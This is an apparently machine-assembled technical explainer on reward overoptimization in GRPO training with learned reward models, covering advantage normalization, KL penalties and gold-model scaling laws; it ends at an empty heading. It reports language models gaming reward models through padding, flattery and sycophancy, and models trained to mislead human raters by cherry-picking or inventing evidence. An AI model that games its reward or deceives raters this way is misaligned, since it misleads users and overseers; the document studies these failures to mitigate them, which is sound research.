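# Reward overoptimization when GRPO trains on a learned reward model

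## What does GRPO do when its reward comes from a learned model?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models. In each training step, the model writes several answers to one prompt, each answer receives a score, and an update shifts the model toward answers like the higher-scoring ones and away from answers like the lower-scoring ones. The scores can come from a program, such as one that compares the last line of a math answer with the known solution, or from a reward model, which is a second neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

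The language model being trained is called the policy. Training raises the reward model's score, which is a proxy reward for the true quality of the policy's answers. Researchers can't measure true quality directly, so they estimate it with a second "gold" reward model that isn't used in training, a judge's win rate, a benchmark, or human judgments. Overoptimization occurs when continued training raises the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. Reward hacking is the specific behaviour, such as padding, that raises a policy's score without improving quality. Papers don't always distinguish the two terms. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) treats a falling benchmark score alongside a rising reward model score as the sign of "reward hacking", which is overoptimization as defined here.

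Reward overoptimization predates GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case from Anthropic. Researchers split their preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, trained policies on the first model and scored the results with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, where the first model overestimated the policy's performance.

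### From preference pairs to scores

Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with one that produces a single number. The training data are comparisons: a prompt, an answer that someone preferred, and an answer that the same person rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the two. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into

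P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

When two answers have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either. With a gap of 1, the judge picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of each choice's probability, averaged over the pairs.

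The formula depends only on the difference rᵢ − rⱼ, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability. The constant could even differ from prompt to prompt without making the fit worse, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. The preference data therefore give no meaning to a score of 2.3 by itself, and an answer with that score is not necessarily better than one that scores 1.1 on another prompt. Developers who want a zero point have to choose one. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI shifted all scores before reinforcement learning began so that answers written by their human labellers averaged zero.

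The fit is also far from perfect. Labellers on that project agreed about 73% of the time, and the reward models correctly predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time. Random disagreement of this kind should mostly average out over many updates, but a consistent error, such as a few extra points for length, will not, because it pushes the policy in the same direction at every update.

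### One training step

Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A step starts with the policy writing a group of G answers to one prompt. G was 64 in that work and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its later reasoning model. The reward model then gives each finished answer one score, and the algorithm turns the scores into advantages, the numbers that set how strongly the update will reinforce or discourage each answer:

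Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean score of the group) / σ

Here σ is the group spread, the standard deviation of the G scores. Take four answers with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 1.5. The squared distances from the mean are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25, so σ is about 1.12 and the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (Some software divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which would give ±1.16 and ±0.39.)

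Scores of 100, 101, 102 and 103 give the same four advantages as 0, 1, 2 and 3, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. This suits a Bradley–Terry reward model, since the preference data don't determine the constant that the subtraction removes. *DeepSeekMath* similarly argues in favour of GRPO that it compares answers to the same question, as the reward model's training data does. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, σ, which removes the size of the gaps between scores, even though Bradley–Terry does determine that size. Scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would therefore give the same advantages too.

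Every token in an answer then receives that answer's advantage. If three paragraphs of a reply are useful and the fourth is filler, all four get the same push. The update itself maximizes this objective:

average over the G answers of [ average over the answer's tokens of ( min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL ) ]

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Clipping limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A token with a positive advantage is therefore no longer pushed up once its probability has grown by more than the fraction ε, and a token with a negative advantage is no longer pushed down once its probability has shrunk by more than that fraction.

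Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, but it does not limit drift over thousands of batches. It had no effect in the *DeepSeekMath* run, which made a single update per batch, because ρ is exactly 1 at the first update. The first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used ε = 10, which lets a token become eleven times as likely before clipping sets in and never stops a token from becoming less likely.

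The last term, the KL penalty, limits long-run drift by penalizing the policy for diverging from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). GRPO subtracts the penalty in the training objective, whereas earlier practice subtracted it from the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* why a learned reward calls for this term. The reward model learned from the reference model's answers, so its scores are trustworthy near that model and less so further away. A program that checks answers doesn't have this limitation, so developers who use one can drop the penalty.

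A single wrong score from the reward model can change the advantage of every answer in a group. Suppose careful readers would have given the fourth answer in the group of four a 1, the same as the second, and that padding earned it the other two points. With scores of 0, 1, 2 and 1, the advantages would have been −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. The mistake raises the padded answer's advantage from 0 to 1.34, which applies to every token, including the padding. It also lowers the best answer's advantage from 1.41 to 0.45 and raises the first answer's slightly, from −1.41 to −1.34. The second answer's advantage falls from 0 to −0.45, so training discourages an answer that it should have neither encouraged nor discouraged.

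If every answer in a group shares a flaw and the reward model penalizes them all equally, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the penalty, so training does nothing to remove the flaw. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects to GRPO partly because it rewards the policy for beating the other samples from the same prompt, whether or not any of them is good. The objection is fair when the score has an absolute meaning, as with right and wrong answers in mathematics, but it has less force against a Bradley–Terry model, whose training doesn't establish an absolute level.

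When a program marks answers as right or wrong, a group in which all are right or all are wrong has identical scores, so its advantages are zero. A reward model gives finely graded scores and will rarely give two different answers exactly the same one. Nearly every group therefore produces an update, even when the differences in score mean very little.

### PPO's critic and the other variants

GRPO is a modification of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The two algorithms use nearly the same clipped objective but compute advantages differently. PPO trains a critic, an extra network that predicts, after each token, how much reward the full answer will receive. If the prediction rises after a phrase, the tokens in it get a positive advantage; if it drops, they get a negative one. (Implementations usually blend such comparisons over many tokens,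 a method called generalized advantage estimation.) PPO can therefore assign different advantages to tokens in the same answer, while GRPO gives them all the same one.

*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds to memory use and computation. It is also hard to train to be accurate at every token, because the reward model scores only the finished answer. Wang and colleagues count four networks that PPO with a reward model keeps in memory (policy, reference model, reward model, critic). GRPO drops the critic and samples more answers per prompt to compensate.

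PPO's critic learns to predict the reward model's score, minus any KL penalty, so it does not provide an independent judgment of quality. If the reward model scores padding too highly, an accurate critic will predict high scores for padding too. Ouyang and colleagues even initialized their critic from the reward model. PPO does offer finer credit assignment within an answer, and a baseline that does not depend on which other answers were sampled in the group.

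Several other methods do without a critic and differ from GRPO mainly in how they scale the scores.

- RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to training from human feedback in *Back to Basics* (2024), subtracts from each answer's score the mean score of the *other* answers and divides by nothing.
- Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), from Liu and colleagues, subtracts the ordinary group mean and removes both the division by σ and the division by answer length that hides in GRPO's average over tokens.
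- REINFORCE++, from Hu and colleagues, uses batch normalization of advantages: it divides by a standard deviation taken over all prompts in the batch, and one version subtracts each group's mean first.

For the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, Dr. GRPO gives advantages of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and RLOO gives −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2. Lambert shows that RLOO's advantages are always Dr. GRPO's multiplied by G / (G − 1), which is 4/3 here. A change in learning rate can offset this factor, so the two methods are equivalent as far as advantages go. The name "GRPO" is also sometimes used for training that leaves out the division by σ. Baldo and colleagues, for example, describe their training as a variant of GRPO but only subtract the group mean.

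### Where learned rewards remain in use

GRPO was first used with learned reward models, in *DeepSeekMath*, although it is best known for training on mathematics and code with automatic checks. The labels used to train these reward models came from a rule that checked whether answers were correct, not from human preferences. Training on about 144,000 questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. Shao and colleagues warned that existing algorithms fully trust the reward signal, although nobody can guarantee that it is reliable. They noted that even a carefully annotated dataset of reasoning steps contained about 20% wrong labels.

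A year later, DeepSeek had stopped using learned rewards for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* instead used rules, such as answer matching and test cases for code, because its developers had seen reward hacking with neural reward models in large-scale training, and retraining those models would have required more resources and added complexity.

A program cannot check the answers for a large share of what people use chat models for, such as writing short stories or counselling. A language model can instead grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, but Baldo and colleagues argue that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. They also note that psychiatrists agree poorly with each other when they rate chatbot replies against a shared rubric. A preference model can pick up qualities that people recognize but cannot list. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues used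 a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences, and for fiction, one fitted to readers' choices between stories. They make a good case for keeping such models, but in the same paper, benchmark scores declined on both tasks when the reward model was the only signal.

DeepSeek also kept learned rewards for general chat. It trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 answer pairs, using another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. The developers kept only the pairs with a clear margin and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favor long answers. Even with these precautions, they used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage, because they found that more steps on that signal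 may lead to reward hacking.

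## How is overoptimization measured, and what shape does it take?

A developer deciding how long to train on a reward model, as DeepSeek did when it settled on 400 steps, needs to know how true quality changes over the run. Having people judge quality is expensive, because it takes many comparisons to tell two similar checkpoints apart and many checkpoints to trace a curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a second reward model instead of human judges. Researchers still use their design, although the original results come from GPT-3 models trained with PPO.

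### A gold model in place of people

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues had it score pairs of answers, marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and collected 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, and scored the policy's answers with both the proxy and the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and a small proxy is similarly unable to capture the preferences of a larger gold model.

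"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses two optimization methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights. It draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means stronger optimization. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a rambling answer about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, up from 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. At 30,000 samples, the selected answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

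The horizontal axis of the plots is the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one. Researchers estimate it by sampling many answers from the current policy. For each answer, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the initial policy and take the natural logarithm, then average the results to get the divergence in nats. At 6 nats, a typical answer from the current policy is about 400 times as likely as it was at the start. Best-of-n needs no estimate, because its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

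### The fitted curves

As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average gold score to zero, wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted these formulas to the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero. That happens when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

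d* = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold score there is βd*. For best-of-n the same calculation gives d* = α/(2β).

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4 in the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at d* = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It has risen by 1.8 at that point. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, with a gain of 1.5 at both 5 and 50 nats, and the whole gain is gone by 148 nats. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak out to 106 nats and raises it to 3.1. Under PPO, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across proxy sizes, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. A modestly better reward model can therefore delay the peak by a lot. The policy's size had less effect on the peak's location. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

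Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain, and it can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality after its peak mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better within that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy would not produce a peak. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score is real and true quality never falls.

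*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall in quality under PPO with open models, but an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy whose scores are all off by the same constant. The ranking is still correct, so best-of-n cannot lower quality. Quality can also fall from the outset, or fall and then recover, depending on which answers the errors favour.

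### What the KL penalty did to the curve

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of various strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had diverged from its starting point. A strong penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, with the same gold score as an unpenalized run at the same divergence. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They cautioned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters.

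Later experiments improved on a fixed penalty. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, three proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter policy. They trained with plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, a version that constrains the proxy reward, and two methods that combine several reward models; most of these runs overoptimized.

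Dai and colleagues also tested the explanation based on unfamiliar answers. They called an answer unsupported if it contained a token that would not occur at that point according to a model of the preference data. Unsupported answers became more common during training. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving supported answers but on only 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Their remedy trains PPO's critic to give unsupported tokens the lowest possible value. With it, the gold score kept rising at divergences where it had already started to fall in KL-penalized runs. This suggests that distance from the starting model is a crude guide to where a reward model fails. GRPO has no critic, so it can't use this remedy without modification.

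In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used Dr. GRPO and periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. They reached higher gold scores this way than with an ordinary KL penalty at any strength they tried. The equivalence with early stopping was found for one kind of penalty in one PPO setup, and this result shows that other ways of restraining a policy can change how much quality it gains.

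### How far the preference data let a policy go

If a developer does limit the divergence, the limit should depend on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. In it, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, no policy can raise average quality by more than

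s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K appears in the formula because selection requires divergence. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is about s√(2 log N) above average, and always choosing it takes about log N nats of divergence. M appears because the number of comparisons limits what the policy can learn. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels carry no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. Beyond log(1 + 2pM) nats, more divergence adds risk without any gain that the data could support.

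The useful budget grows very slowly with data. Ten times as much data adds about 2.3 nats to it, and with p = 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on quality by only 11%. The theorem limits the gain but does not predict the decline after a peak.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M, and 57.1% for M. Returns to preference data clearly diminish fast, but the exact formula is less certain. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and left policy training to future work. PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit in nats taken from these experiments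 would probably be too strict for PPO, and nobody knows how to convert it for GRPO.

### Substitutes for a gold model

A gold model measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but it can't detect a difference between those labels and what people actually want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Outside a synthetic experiment there is no gold model, and a second reward model fitted to similar human data may share the proxy's mistakes. Checking the proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons isn't enough either. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy correlates only weakly with the quality of the trained policy.

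The cheapest substitute is a judge's win rate, the share of prompts on which a strong language model prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer. Judges tend to favour long answers. In *Lecture 9* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert recalls a 7-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4 on the judge-scored benchmark AlpacaEval but was clearly weaker than frontier models in real use. A win rate can also be circular. In Ackermann and colleagues' chat experiments, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the training preferences and then judged the results, so a high win rate shows that the policy produces answers GPT-4.1-Nano prefers.

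AlpacaEval's maintainers responded with a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the policy would win if both answers were equally long. This removes the reward for padding but not for headings, flattery or a confident tone, so a policy that switched from padding to flattery would appear to have stopped overoptimizing. The measure can also underrate a policy whose longer answers are more useful.

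Benchmarks with known answers are harder to game, but they cover only part of what a chat model is for and can miss the damage completely. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on offline benchmarks, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said. Benchmark scores can also fall without overoptimization. If a reward model for friendly conversation is the only training signal, mathematics scores may drop because nothing in training maintains the skill, even though the policy has not exploited any error in the reward model.

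Human raters seem closest to the real target, but users in A/B tests also missed the GPT-4o problem and preferred the update, although a few expert testers said that something felt off. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how far raters' approval can diverge from correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used PPO to train a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, then gave people three minutes to judge each one. With a reward model fitted to general chat preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. With one fitted to judgments on the task itself, raters accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0% before. The trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. Raters with unlimited time would presumably do better, but quick judgments like these are the usual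 alternative to a gold model.

No substitute measure of true quality is reliable on its own, but disagreements between these measures can show how the model is raising its score. If a judge's win rate rises while its length-controlled win rate stays flat, the model may be padding its answers. The model may be getting more persuasive if approval rises while checked correctness stays flat.

### Training steps or KL divergence?

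The choice of horizontal axis can decide which of two algorithms appears to overoptimize faster. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to steps. Suppose algorithms A and B both follow the example curve above, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, but A adds 0.01 to d at each step and B adds 0.02. At step 200, A has a gold score of 1.4 and B has 1.8. At step 600, A has 1.7 and B is close to zero. Plotted against training steps, B appears to overoptimize faster, but plotted against KL divergence, the two curves are identical. Halving B's learning rate might make the curves match when plotted against steps too.

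KL plots have the opposite weakness, because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward model's score. If an algorithm C matched A's scores at every step but also reshuffled its phrasing, doubling its divergence, both would peak at the same step, but C at 40 nats and A at 20. On a KL plot, C would seem to resist overoptimization for longer. For this reason, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak. That plot is a fairer comparison when both algorithms train on the same reward model.

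GRPO's objective averages the KL penalty over an answer's tokens, whereas the formulas above use the KL divergence of whole answers, so the two values are not directly comparable. For example, 0.05 nats per token amounts to 15 nats for a 300-token answer.

Nobody appears to have published a proxy–gold scaling law fitted to GRPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to GPT-4 win rates for methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. *RePO* (2025) did something similar with a measure of reward margin in place of KL. For GRPO, *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a peak followed by a decline with a Bradley–Terry reward model, Ackermann and colleagues plot gold score against KL without fitting a curve,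 and *Better Call Reward* (2026) tabulates three early checkpoints of a run whose proxy was a handmade score for surface features. At least some GRPO runs therefore show the same rise and fall, but without fitted values of α and β a developer cannot calculate in advance where a run will peak.

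## Does dividing by the group spread strengthen or weaken the pull toward reward model errors?

Dr. GRPO and RLOO only subtract a mean from each answer's score, while GRPO also divides by the group spread σ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the step that changes what GRPO optimizes. The division can slow or speed the exploitation of a reward model, depending on the kind of error. It limits the influence of a rare answer that the reward model greatly overrates, but it magnifies small errors when the answers in a group are about equally good.

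### What the division removes

Adding a constant to every score in a group changes neither the scores' distances from the mean nor σ. Multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies both the distances and σ by that number, so it cancels when GRPO divides the distances by σ.

GRPO therefore gives the scores 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 the same advantages as 0, 1, 2 and 3, from −1.34 to 1.34. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge would prefer the best answer to the worst only 50.7% of the time in the first group, compared with 95% in the second.

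Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in a group of two answers with different scores, the advantages are always 1 and −1. A lead of 0.001 therefore counts as much as a lead of 10. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps between scores still matter, but their overall size does not. Whenever the scores differ, the advantages average 0 and their squares average 1.

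### The cap on a single answer

This fixed total limits how large any one advantage can be. Let A be the advantage of one answer in a group of G. The other advantages must add up to −A, and their squares total at least A² / (G − 1), which happens when they are all equal. All the squares together total G, so

A² + A² / (G − 1) ≤ G, and therefore A ≤ √(G − 1)

The cap is 2.65 for a group of 8, 3.87 for 16 and 7.94 for 64. (It is slightly lower in software that divides by G − 1 when computing σ, at 2.47 for a group of 8.) *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limit. It also shows that as one score grows without bound, its advantage approaches the cap and the others approach −1/√(G − 1), or −0.38 for a group of 8.

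Suppose a reward model correctly scores seven answers at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The eighth answer should score 1.5, but the model may overrate it.

| Score of the eighth answer | Its advantage in GRPO | Its advantage without division by σ | GRPO advantage of the best other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 2.51 | 7.44 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 86.2 | −0.33 |

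Raising the score from 10 to 100 increases the answer's advantage by only 5% in GRPO, but multiplies it by almost 12 without division by the group spread. An outlier score therefore can't dominate a GRPO update the way it could if the update only subtracted the mean.

This protection weakens the training signal from the other seven answers. When the overrated answer scores 100, GRPO discourages even the best of the seven, and the gap in advantage between the best and worst of them falls from 3.21 to 0.09. The policy then learns almost nothing about real quality from that prompt while still learning to produce the overrated answer.

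The cap also doesn't stop an exploit from spreading. If k of the 8 answers use the exploit and are overrated by the same huge amount, each gets an advantage of about √((8 − k)/k), which is 2.65 for k = 1, 1 for k = 4 and 0.38 for k = 7. The total push toward the exploit, summed over these answers, rises from 2.65 to 4 and then falls back to 2.65. The push disappears only when all eight answers use the exploit, because subtracting the mean then cancels the overrating.

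### Near-ties at full size

An answer can reach the cap with a small score. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies language models that recommend items, with scores based on the share of respondents who named an item. Suppose one of eight recommendation lists contains an item that one respondent in 40 named, and the other seven contain nothing that anyone named. The first list scores 0.025, the others score zero, and the first list gets an advantage of 2.65. It would get the same advantage if all 40 respondents had named the item.

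Dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, changes the relative weight of groups much less when answers are scored only as right or wrong. In a group of 8 with at least one right and one wrong answer, σ is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Finely graded scores have no such lower limit on σ. One of the runs with graded scores in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* diverged, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The paper treats this as a worst case, because a different model trained normally on the same kind of score once its developers added a length control.

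To see what this does to a reward model's errors, write each score as r = q + e, where q is the answer's true quality and e is the error. If the two are independent, their variances add:

σ² = σ_q² + σ_e²

The error's share of the variance is σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²), which grows as the answers get closer in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses this decomposition to explain why normalization can hurt when scores are noisy and close together. After the division, the error's contribution to the advantage has a typical size of σ_e / σ. The table keeps the error's standard deviation at 0.3 while the differences in quality shrink.

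| Spread of true quality | Group spread σ | Error's share of the variance | Error part of the advantage in GRPO | Error part without division by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.04 | 8% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Dividing by the group spread changes the size of the group's whole update but not the error's share of it. Without the division, the update shrinks to about a third of its size between the first row and the third row, while the part due to error stays constant. With the division, the update stays the same size, so the part due to error grows as the part due to differences in quality shrinks.

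Whether dividing by the group spread (σ) leads to exploitation depends on whether the reward model's errors repeat. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language model agents, proves that dividing by σ amplifies random noise in the gradient on prompts with low reward variance. This noise mostly averages out, but a reward model's errors often don't, because the model gives the same answer the same score every time, and similar answers often share the same error.

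Suppose four equally good answers are 300, 310, 320 and 330 words long. Without length bias, each would score 2.70, but the reward model adds 0.001 points per word, so the scores are 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. GRPO then gives the longest answer an advantage of 1.34, the same as if the scores were 3, 4, 5 and 6. The same thing happens on every other prompt where the answers are equally good. A length bias too small to matter when answers differ in quality can therefore still make answers longer through near-tie groups, in which all answers receive almost the same score.

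The independence assumption is a simplification. Longer answers may really be better at first, in which case part of the "error" is useful. Errors may also grow during training, as Dai and colleagues' results on unsupported answers suggest. Their share of the variance would then rise faster than in the table.

### Early and late in a run

At the start of a run, the answers to most prompts differ a lot in quality, and the error part of the advantage is about the same with or without the division. The main effect of dividing is then the cap, which slows the exploitation of large outliers. Near-ties matter more later in the run. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that answers to the same prompt become closer in overall quality as training proceeds, and it therefore phases out a score for overall quality over 800 steps.

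The timing varies between prompts, though. An easy prompt can produce nearly tied scores throughout training, since eight correct answers to a question about the capital of France differ only in style even at the first step. The cap can also matter again late in a run if the policy starts producing a new kind of response that scores very high.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that ordinary policy-gradient training, without the division, is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to the answers the policy is likely to give. The minimum time to gain a fixed amount of reward scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

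The limit slows gains in true quality as well as in the proxy reward. Training can be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if its scores are too close together. Razin and colleagues say that their experiments support the theory's implications for GRPO as well as RLOO, so dividing by σ may not remove the limit completely.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, is useful. With right-or-wrong scores, they show that the variance of a prompt's scores limits the curvature of the training objective, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the policy moves. Where the variance is low, the gradient changes slowly, so a larger step is safe, and dividing by σ provides one.

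Their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K fit the argument. Training accuracy with and without the division overlapped for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, it was higher with the division, by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the division made no clear difference.

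These rewards were exact, however. When answers are marked right or wrong, low variance means that one or two answers differ from the rest in correctness, a difference worth learning from. Low variance in a reward model's scores can instead mean that the scores differ only because of the model's errors.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a related failure in agents rewarded mainly for completing a long task. In groups where every attempt failed, a tiny additional reward supplied most of the variance, and dividing by σ scaled it up to full size. The division was the only difference between catastrophic and benign training. The additional reward did not come from a preference model, but a small stylistic bias in one could dominate a group with nearly tied scores in the same way.

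Two experiments on open-ended tasks directly tested dividing by the group spread. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a Bradley–Terry reward. Removing the division raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its score on a creative writing test from 61.1 to 68.1. The division had little effect on math problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

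*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* gives the example of one group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, σ, gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The paper instead multiplies that distance by 6, which gives −3, 0 and 3 in the first group and −0.3, 0 and 0.3 in the second. The two methods give the same advantages when σ is about 0.17. When σ is smaller, the fixed multiplier gives weaker updates than dividing by σ.

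In one comparison, runs with and without the division behaved similarly at first. Later, the run without it improved faster on both the training reward and IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, and reached a higher peak. Near-tie amplification would produce this timing. However, the comparison used only one pair of runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, and the reward combined rubric grades, a language model's overall score and automatic checks.

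Both experiments suggest that the division lowers quality somewhat when scores are graded and imperfect. Neither tracked a gold score alongside the proxy reward, so they don't establish that the division made the policy exploit errors faster. *GARDO* (2025) gives more direct evidence from experiments on image generators, where removing the division reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

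### PPO, AdamW and the weight of each prompt

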